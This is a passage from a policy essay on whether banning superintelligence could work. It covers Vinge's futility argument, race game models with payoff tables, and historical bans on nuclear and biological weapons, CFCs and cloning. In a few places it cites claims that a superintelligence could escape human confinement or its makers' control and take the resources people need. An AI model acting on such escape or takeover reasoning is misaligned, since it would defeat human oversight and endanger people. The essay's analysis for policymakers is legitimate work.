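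If it is right, the outcome depends mostly on the final goals. A superintelligence that cared nothing for people would still want the land and energy they live on, and people should expect to lose that contest for the same reason that the novice loses at chess. One that really shared people's aims would be just as effective in pursuing them. Bostrom made a hopeful version of this point in his reply to Vinge. He argued that whoever builds the superintelligence can shape its values, so the way to predict the future is to work out what the builders value. This assumes that they will succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Whether they can is uncertain, but the uncertainty comes mostly from the engineering rather than from the supposed strangeness of superhuman thought, and research can reduce it.

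Vinge's own sketches of the aftermath range from human extinction to a golden age with something like immortality, and the only comparison he felt able to make was with the rise of humankind. In its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies whose top level stands for changes as large as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave the top level an 11 per cent chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. Experts thought the most likely level, at 35 per cent, was a technology of the century, like electricity. The panel's record is a reason not to rely heavily on these figures, but the respondents evidently don't think the outcome is entirely unpredictable, since they consider some levels much more likely than others.

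The outcome also looks stranger the sooner it arrives. Hanson observed in the 1998 exchange that most people already accept that intelligent life could become unrecognisable over a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that this could happen within a few years.

### What a legislator can still foresee

If the strong claim were true, nearly everyone in this debate would have to withdraw a prediction. Kurzweil could not promise a happy merger with the machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares could not be confident that everyone will die. Vinge also predicted something about life after the Singularity when he argued that no one could keep a superintelligence locked up, because a mind a million times faster than its jailers would find a way out.

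Vinge's claim about bans concerns how people will behave before the Singularity. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, even if every government feared it. The goldfish comparison doesn't apply to this claim, because the people competing for an advantage would be ordinary humans. Popper's argument does apply, because he was attacking claims that history must arrive at a certain stage through discoveries that nobody has made yet. In 1998 Vinge himself was wary of pairing the idea that the Singularity is good with the idea that it is inevitable, noting that this combination had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not they were true. He can still hold that competition makes a ban *likely* to fail, but he has to support that with evidence about incentives.

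Legislators have to set limits before they know the outcome. Yampolskiy quotes the lawyer Yavar Bathaee, who thinks unpredictable AI makes it "very unlikely" that the law can properly encourage or deter particular effects. Unpredictability is a serious problem for liability, because courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. It matters less for a rule that forbids a measurable step, such as a training run above a certain size, because a developer can obey that rule without knowing what the finished system would do. Legislators still have to judge which steps come before the danger.

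Nor does a legislator need to decide between Legg and the panel. Let *p* be the chance of a disastrous intelligence explosion if there is no limit, *q* the chance that the limit would prevent it, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the limit. On a simple reckoning, the limit is worth having if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

If the loss would be a thousand times the cost, and the limit had a one-in-ten chance of working, *p* would only have to exceed 1 per cent. Critics rightly complain that a large enough *L* can justify almost anything, and *C* may include deaths that medicines found by AI would have prevented. But the calculation shows that a legislator can act sensibly without knowing the date.

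The date matters more for deciding when to act. A rule that takes effect in a fixed year relies on the forecasts being right, and the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 had nearly come true before its survey closed. Tying the rule to something regulators can measure avoids this problem, provided they measure often enough and set the threshold well below the dangerous level. The early stages of an explosion could look much like a fizzle.

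Vinge would have objected to *q*, because he thought a ban had almost no chance of working. If he was right, no estimate of *p* could justify one.

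## Does competition make a ban futile?

Vinge dismissed prohibition in three sentences of his 1993 paper, and most later arguments against a ban repeat them in some form. Vinge's reasoning can be written as three steps:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic".
2. The advantage is so attractive that work would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of where it led.
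3. Forbidding the work therefore only ensures that "someone else will get them first".

The argument is persuasive largely because of the word "every" in its first step. A government that fears superintelligence may still want better weapons, faster drug design and cheaper office work, and it can't easily tell which improvement will be dangerous. It also benefits from AI long before anyone builds a superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes these early benefits in its model of competing states.

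The third step is weaker, because "someone else" has to be somebody the ban doesn't bind. If one country stops alone, many others could continue. If every state able to build superintelligence has agreed to stop, the first to resume must want superintelligence more than it fears the consequences. Vinge assumes that some state would, but he doesn't explain why the incentive to compete would outweigh a state's deadly fear for its own survival.

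People still make this argument. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

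### Would somebody build it eventually?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the broader technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones arrive. Even if nobody worked on a technology directly, progress in other fields would keep making it easier to develop, until "even a tiny effort" was enough. If this is right, a ban on superintelligence would become harder to maintain every year.

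The conjecture supports Vinge less than it seems to. Bostrom describes two ways it could be false. Some technologies might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology they could have, even while other research continues. A permanent ban is meant to bring about the second outcome, so anyone who cites the conjecture against such a ban is assuming what they need to prove. The conjecture also doesn't include a date, so a ban that delayed superintelligence by fifty years would be consistent with it. That delay could be well worth having if researchers used the time to learn how to control a superintelligent machine.

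Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. This is less reassuring for a superintelligence than for a stored weapon, because a superintelligence might act without anyone deciding to use it.

### Giving up a machine or giving up a field

In 2000 Bill Joy called for the "relinquishment" of research that could lead to self-replicating machines, including robots more intelligent than people. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real and said he often ended up defending Joy's forecasts against sceptics. But he objected to Joy's remedy, arguing that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, and that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

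Yet Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He wrote that any disagreement with Joy was about the "granularity" of what to give up.

If engineers can give up self-copying devices and carry on with the rest of nanotechnology, competition doesn't make every prohibition futile. Superintelligence is similar to those devices because it is a specific goal that most users of AI don't need. But banning it could also be like banning a whole field, because the methods that lead towards it also improve ordinary products.

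Kurzweil's two objections are also in tension. If the research is so valuable that giving it up would be economic suicide, large companies probably do it openly with investors' money. A ban that drove it underground would cut off much of that money, so a secret project would probably be slower unless a government paid for it.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, calls relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and warns that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". The second objection is separate from futility, because a ban could work and still require more surveillance than people would tolerate.

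McGinnis's law-review essay *Accelerating AI* (2010) argued that if the United States alone gave up AI development, rogue states would have a greater incentive to pursue it. He also argued that a worldwide agreement would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, and would be harder to check because a bomb requires substantial infrastructure, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage".

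Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath, like the one doctors take, not to do such work. McGinnis expected many to refuse because they didn't share Joy's forecasts, and thought governments and private industry would tempt or pressure the rest into breaking it. His best point was that even conscientious scientists couldn't reliably keep the oath, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

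McGinnis limited this verdict to "current technology and current geopolitics", and the technology has since changed. Frontier developers train their models in large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a project in a garage, though better methods could reduce the compute they need. He also thought the fear of uncontrollable machines was overblown, and wanted the government to fund "friendly AI" through peer-reviewed grants. His essay therefore doesn't really test Vinge's second step, which concerns governments that are terrified of the technology but keep developing it.

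### Prevention as a defeater

Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for things that could stop an intelligence explosion. They can be situational, such as disasters and resource shortages, or motivational, where people or machines don't want to continue or stop others from doing so. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. He thinks active prevention by legal, financial or military means is "entirely possible" but doubts it could last indefinitely. He also thinks it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters, and he gives no probabilities.

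When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. But they were considering prevention by one country, the case in which Vinge's third step is strongest.

A supporter of the Singularity could answer that reluctance has to fail only once, because a single superhuman AI that valued creating more intelligent successors might make the explosion inevitable. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if such an AI comes first. If other superhuman AIs exist before it, they might be able to restrain it.

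### A race between two states

Whether fear can outweigh the prize depends on how large each is, as a simple game with invented numbers shows. Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence. A state that races alone gains 10, and a state that holds back while the other races gets nothing. If both race, they gain 5 each. If both hold back, they gain 3 each from safer uses of AI. But if either races, a disaster follows with probability *p*, in which case each state loses 100 and gains nothing.

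The expected payoffs are:

- racing alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
- racing together: 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*
- holding back alone: −100*p*
- holding back together: 3

| Chance of disaster, *p* | Race together | Race alone | Hold back alone | Hold back together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.95 | 8.9 | −1 | 3 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 5.6 | −4 | 3 |
| 10% | −5.5 | −1 | −10 | 3 |

When *p* is 1 per cent, both states would rather race than accept joint restraint, so neither wants a ban. This remains true until *p* reaches 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent.

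At 4 per cent, both would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 5.6 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 0.8 instead of −4 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge is right that a mere promise to stop would fail here. The dilemma ends at 7/110, or about 6.4 per cent, where racing alone yields no more than joint restraint.

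At 10 per cent, the two states are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where a joint ban and joint racing are both stable. Neither state would gain by breaking the ban, since it gets 3 from joint restraint and −1 from racing alone. But a state whose rival is already racing gets −5.5 if it joins in and −10 if it doesn't. Two terrified governments could therefore keep racing, as Vinge expected, although both would prefer to stop, or they could keep a ban that both want.

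The percentages depend on the invented payoffs. If the loss from the disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the prisoner's dilemma would end at 0.7 per cent. If a tax, for example, halved the gain from racing alone, the dilemma would disappear.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. That advantage would make winning more valuable, but it would also make racing more dangerous, because a state that expected to lose might go to war first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes cumulative existential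 risks.

### How much trust a ban needs

Above 6.4 per cent, each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If *t* is that probability, holding back is the better choice when

*t* > (5 − 5*p*) / (105*p* − 2)

| Chance of disaster, *p* | Trust needed, *t* |
|---|---|
| 7% | 87% |
| 8% | 72% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 5% |

The more dangerous the race, the less trust a ban requires. Suppose inspections raise each state's confidence in the other's compliance from 40 to 60 per cent. When *p* is 10 per cent, this increase is enough to make both hold back. When *p* is 4 per cent, it makes no difference, because each state would race even if it were certain that the other would not. Verification alone cannot sustain a ban that both sides want to break, although penalties for a proven breach might.

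Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a story to show how people might end up in the bad outcome. Two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable, and both like candles. Neither would light one if they lived there alone. But once one neighbour has lit a candle, the other doesn't make the house any safer by going without.

Conitzer finds this outcome strange, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours have always burned tiny, harmless candles, and one day they can buy only huge ones. AI developers are likewise used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious systems, so each expects the others to pursue recursive self-improvement too. If he is right, a clear agreement on where the danger starts could help even before anyone enforces it, because it would change what developers expect of each other.

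### When the assumptions change

In the game, two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each instead brings its own independent chance of disaster, *p*, the risk when both race is 2*p* − *p*². When *p* is between 4.8 and 6.4 per cent, each state would like to be the only racer but would rather hold back than join a race, as in the game of chicken. Above 6.4 per cent, each does better to hold back whatever its rival does, so the ban needs no trust.

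Conitzer gets the same contrast from a simpler model, in which a side that races gains 1 but imposes an expected harm of *r* on both sides. When *r* is 1.5 and the risks from each side are additive, restraint is the best choice whatever the other side does. If the risks aren't additive, the game is a stag hunt.

How much risk another project adds depends on where the danger comes from. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, every project may fail for the same reason, and a second one adds little risk. If the danger comes from mistakes particular to each project, each new project adds more risk. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The excuse that others will build it anyway holds only to the extent that the projects' risks overlap.

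More players make restraint harder. When *p* is 10 per cent, a state needs to be 53 per cent confident that nobody else will race. For that, if it has five rivals deciding independently, each would have to be 88 per cent likely to hold back. With ten rivals, the figure rises to 94 per cent.

Disagreement about the danger can be just as damaging. If one government puts *p* at 10 per cent and the other at 3, the second will race regardless of what the first does. The first knows this and races too, because that is its best response, so the less worried government in effect decides for both. Even two governments that agree on 10 per cent may race if each thinks the other is less worried, so convincing each of them privately of the danger is not enough.

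States may also be unequal. Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard, and assume, based on expert surveys, a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a state that raced wins. They find worlds in which both states race, both pause, or either outcome is stable. In another, which they call Subversion, the frontrunner pauses out of caution and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it.

Applied to two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds, with the loss from catastrophe measured in multiples of the value of winning safely:

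| Conditions | Loss at which a joint pause holds | Loss at which a state pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A government that expects catastrophe to mean extinction could easily rate the loss higher than any of these figures. But a state that pauses in this model can still win later, because pausing means choosing maximum safety over speed. The results therefore support a careful joint delay better than a permanent ban, under which nobody gets the prize. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. These are good evidence of worry, but weaker evidence that it would lead governments to give up an advantage.

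### Should rivals see each other's progress?

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives reason to doubt that openness helps. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins, and the probability of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to another. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

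If skill ranges from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity between them raise the danger. Information about rivals raises it too, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level, adding teams can reduce the risk, since a reckless, low-skilled team is less likely to win.

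Openness has the opposite effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, of racing and pacing, only pacing is stable, meaning that the firms deliberately slow down so that safety research can catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, as in the stag hunt.

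Both firms do better by pacing when the effective risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. For example, suppose joint progress at full speed raises profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so pacing is better for both firms once the risk is above about 5 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as harm. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down more readily.

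Hiding progress makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. By contrast, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once and can't react to cheating, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Under a ban, governments would want to detect breaches so they could respond, and the threat of joining the race could then deter cheating. But that threat works only if the rival can still catch up, which it couldn't do if an intelligence explosion finished before anyone noticed the breach.

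## What do earlier bans on technologies show?

Competition does not make every ban futile, since many countries able to build nuclear weapons do not have them. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). In 2026 there are nine, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

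One case isn't enough to judge by, since some bans have done much better than the nuclear one and others much worse. It helps to compare them by how strong the temptation was, whether lawmakers could define what they were forbidding, whether anyone could detect a breach, who enforced the ban, and how long it has held.

### Countries that could have built the bomb

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his numbers described what might happen "unless we are successful". He got a partial test ban that summer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under it, five nuclear powers keep their weapons and promise to work towards disarmament, while all other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections. Governments acted on the forecast, so it wasn't simply wrong.

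Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces McNamara's estimates, which list eight countries that could carry out a first test within about six years:

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation, as judged in 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No bomb |
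| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Has weapons, but doesn't confirm it |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No bomb |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No bomb |

Only three of the eight countries built weapons, and motivation predicted which ones did better than ability. Canada was closer to being able to build a bomb than Israel or India, but never built one. This is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that whatever can happen will happen, at least for a technology that a country can do without.

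Some countries that did not build nuclear weapons had American protection instead. Others met resistance. Egypt, for example, asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused. In 1985 American intelligence analysts concluded that the incentives to build a bomb had been weaker than their predecessors thought, and that the disadvantages had grown. Lavoy partly credits the two superpowers, which worked together to enforce the treaty. Inspections contributed less than people had hoped, because India made its 1974 device in supposedly peaceful facilities.

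The treaty is now under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) describes the background, which included Iran's breaches of its inspection duties, American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and the rapid growth of China's arsenal. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, only six countries have joined the original four nuclear powers since Kennedy spoke, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its weapons.

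### A ban with no inspectors

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. The United States had announced the end of its own germ-weapons programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain proposed a treaty, which the Soviet Union opposed at first but later helped to draft in its final form. But in 1972, the year it signed, the Soviet Union was also starting a "massive expansion" of its own programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and that programme became by far the largest ever.

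The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose. Members may keep dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful uses, but not in types or quantities that only a weapon would explain. This makes sense as law, but breaches are hard to detect because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and the convention has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Other countries learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors. The first important one, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989.

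Mistrust may have made the breach worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports on a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that American intelligence had spread false stories that the United States was continuing its programme, which it had ended. The stories helped to convince Soviet officials, who appear to have increased anthrax production partly because they believed the United States was doing the same. The race game shows how such mistrust can undo a ban.

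Vinge could fairly cite this case as support, since one side stopped and the other went ahead. But the United States did not restart its programme when it learned that the other side had continued. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and little military use for biological ones, so being behind did it little harm. A state that fell behind in a race to superintelligence might feel less secure.

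### A ban that industry could live with

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful ban. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap and useful in refrigerators and spray cans, so companies stood to lose money from limits. But chemical companies could develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. The protocol at first required members only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened it into a phase-out once they knew more about the damage and the substitutes, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

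The protocol names particular molecules, so there is little to argue about in what it covers, and scientists can measure those molecules in the air. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for switching to substitutes.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. The breach went unnoticed for about six years, but it did little lasting harm because it was modest and the ozone layer changes slowly.

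### Cloned and edited babies

Many countries forbid reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Germany banned it in 1990, six years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal ban. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human, though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

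The ban on human cloning only partly explains why there are no known cases. Most cloned animal embryos die, so any doctor who tried it on people would expect many failed pregnancies. Human cloning also offers very little benefit, since a cloned child gives no army or company an advantage and infertile couples have other treatments.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui is known to have breached restrictions on heritable gene editing, which makes changes that a child can pass on to its own children. He edited human embryos to make them resistant to HIV. His work became public in November 2018, after twin girls were born, and a third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. A group of prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium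 in 2019, but governments have not adopted one by treaty.

The rule was clear enough, since anyone can tell whether a doctor has implanted an edited embryo. But nobody was watching for violations, and the punishment came only after the births. The breach was tolerable because it affected three children and gave no one else a strong reason to copy it. The temptation may be growing, since American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

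Biologists had shown earlier that they could restrain themselves without a law. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied for about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced the pause with safety rules. The field was small and had little commercial money in it, and everyone expected to resume work, so the pause is a better precedent for slowing research than for banning it permanently.

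### Talks that lose to a veto

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed limits on them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In 1995, governments used the same convention to ban blinding laser weapons before armies were widely using them. Armies have a much stronger incentive to use autonomous weapons, and they are already using AI to choose targets.

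The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 could have started negotiations on a binding treaty but did not. By one campaign group's count, 98 states supported such a treaty or were open to it, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. But decisions require consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Their opposition was already expected on the opening day, when Le Poidevin (2026) reported it in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

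Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the original proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. During the final night, the "protocol" became an "instrument", whose legal force the states left open. By half past three in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. An expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss chair's government called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

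Løvold, who wants a treaty, concludes that its supporters will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments have done this before, leaving this forum to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine ban after Russia invaded Ukraine. A treaty among willing countries can still reduce the harm from landmines, because fewer minefields are laid. A treaty on superintelligence would do much less if the countries best able to build it stayed out.

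### Technologies nobody remembers

All five cases are famous, which biases the sample. People remember weapons that appeared and treaties that failed, but a technology that somebody quietly dropped leaves little record outside an archive.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects such cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which produced no weapons. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, cancelled a ten-year project to build "machines that think". Maas has also described a list of about 160 possible cases, many of which still need proper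 study.

The list corrects one bias but can introduce another, by counting a weapon as a case of restraint when a state dropped it only because it was too expensive or didn't work. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time seem at least as good an explanation. It's also impossible to calculate a success rate from the 160 cases, because no one knows how many tempting technologies there have been in total.

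AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not fall directly on them. This excludes projects that failed because they cost too much. The test also requires more altruism than a ban on superintelligence would, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its makers along with everyone else. Fear for oneself is usually a stronger motive than concern for strangers, but it only restrains people who believe in the danger.

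### What the successful bans had in common

| Technology | Temptation | Could the rule define it? | Could others see a breach? | Who enforced it? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong for some states | Yes | Often, but not always in time | Inspectors and the great powers | Nine nuclear states, 56 years after the treaty took effect |
| Biological weapons | Weak for states with nuclear arms | By purpose only | Poorly | Nobody in particular | In force since 1975, with one enormous breach |
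| CFCs | Moderate, then weak | Yes, by molecule | Yes, in the air | Trade rules and a fund | In force since 1989, with limited cheating |
| Cloned or edited babies | Weak | Yes | Rarely before birth | National courts | No known clone, three edited children |
| Autonomous weapons | Strong | States disagree | Poorly | Nobody | No ban after twelve years of talks |

In the cases in this table, having a substitute for the banned technology seems to matter more than inspections. The ban on cloning has held even though nobody searches fertility clinics for clones. Japan and West Germany had American protection in place of their own nuclear weapons, refrigerator makers had other chemicals, and the United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear bombs. Where the most powerful states want the technology itself, as with autonomous weapons, the support of a large majority of other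 countries has not been enough to secure a ban.

The possible substitute for superintelligence is AI that falls well short of it. But improving that AI may bring superintelligence closer, whereas improving a substitute for CFCs doesn't turn it into a CFC. The weaker AI is also worth less to a general who thinks the enemy may get superintelligence.

Maas is cautious about AI for similar reasons. Past projects were easier to abandon when they needed many years of work with no profit along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. Maas considers all three conditions weaker for AI than for the technologies people gave up. AI developers sell each new model, and several companies and countries compete. Public dislike is the condition most open to change.

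Great-power support could make up for some of this, as it did for the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep the bomb from spreading even though they were enemies, but they were protecting an advantage they already had. A ban on superintelligence would require the leading powers to give up something they hope to get, which is closer to the limits proposed in the autonomous-weapons talks.

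### Jet engines in 1920

In June 2026 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, compared banning superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft didn't fly until 1939. Lawmakers in 1920 would have been forbidding a machine that nobody knew how to build, without knowing its risks or benefits, and an effective ban would have deprived the world of cheap long-distance travel. A ban in Britain alone would also have given Germany a lead, because engineers in both countries developed jet engines independently in the 1930s.

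The comparison is weaker on timing. In 1920 no company employed thousands of engineers to build a jet engine within a few years, or used early versions to design better ones, whereas AI companies are trying to do the equivalent of both. It can also be sensible to ban a technology before it exists or is widely used. Germany's law on cloning came before Dolly the sheep, and blinding lasers were banned before they were in general use. The drafters of those rules knew what harm they wanted to prevent, even though they didn't know exactly how the technology would work.

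A deeper difference is how many people a mistake could kill. When an early jet crashed, it killed the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. Investigators studied the wreckage and engineers corrected the design, which is how flying became so safe. This only works if most people survive the accident. The analogy therefore assumes that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than an aeroplane, which is the main question in dispute, and anyone who already believed that would have no reason to ban it. LeCun's point about benefits still stands after all of these replies, because a ban that prevented no disaster would still deprive people of large benefits.

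### When one breach is enough

Every ban in the table has failed in part, but the failures were tolerable. Nine nuclear states are far better than twenty-five, and three gene-edited children didn't change the human species. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a ban on it would have to work without any failures. By that standard, non-proliferation failed when India tested its bomb, four years after the NPT took effect.

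A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose ten governments or companies could build a superintelligence, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of secretly starting a project that will succeed unless someone stops it. If *s* is the yearly chance that a given one of them starts such a project and nobody stops it, the chance of at least one success in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰ᵀ.

| Share of secret projects stopped in time | Chance of a success within 10 years | Within 50 years |
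|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 99% |
| Half | 39% | 92% |
| Nine in ten | 10% | 39% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 1% | 5% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation treats the ten states as independent, although one state's cheating would tempt the others. Still, the calculation shows why a ban that looks reliable in any given year can be nearly certain to fail over a lifetime, and why a ten-year ban is far more realistic than a permanent one.

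A developer could also break a ban well before it had built a superintelligence. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a clinic, and he finished the forbidden act before anyone could respond. But a project that needs years of work and a great deal of compute gives other governments time to step in, provided the law forbids an early enough stage and they notice the breach. Noticing can take years, as with the Soviet germ programme, where seventeen years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection.

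## What would a ban have to forbid, and could breaches be found?

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it, since a court can do little about a machine that has already escaped its makers' control. The ban therefore has to forbid some earlier act that drafters can define and inspectors can detect. The main candidates are attempts to build superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, very large training runs, and research that makes AI more efficient.

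### Four things to forbid

A ban would most obviously target superintelligence itself. *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, by Castel and Castel, quotes Bostrom's definition, which requires an intellect to outperform people "greatly" and in "virtually all domains of interest". Lawyers could dispute the meaning of "greatly" and "virtually" for years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty with a blunter test that nobody can safely run: whether an AI "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

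A ban on only the finished machine would interfere with very little harmless work, but it would allow every step except the last. Developers may not know which step that is, because they can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A company could break the law by accident, or claim to be building something less powerful.

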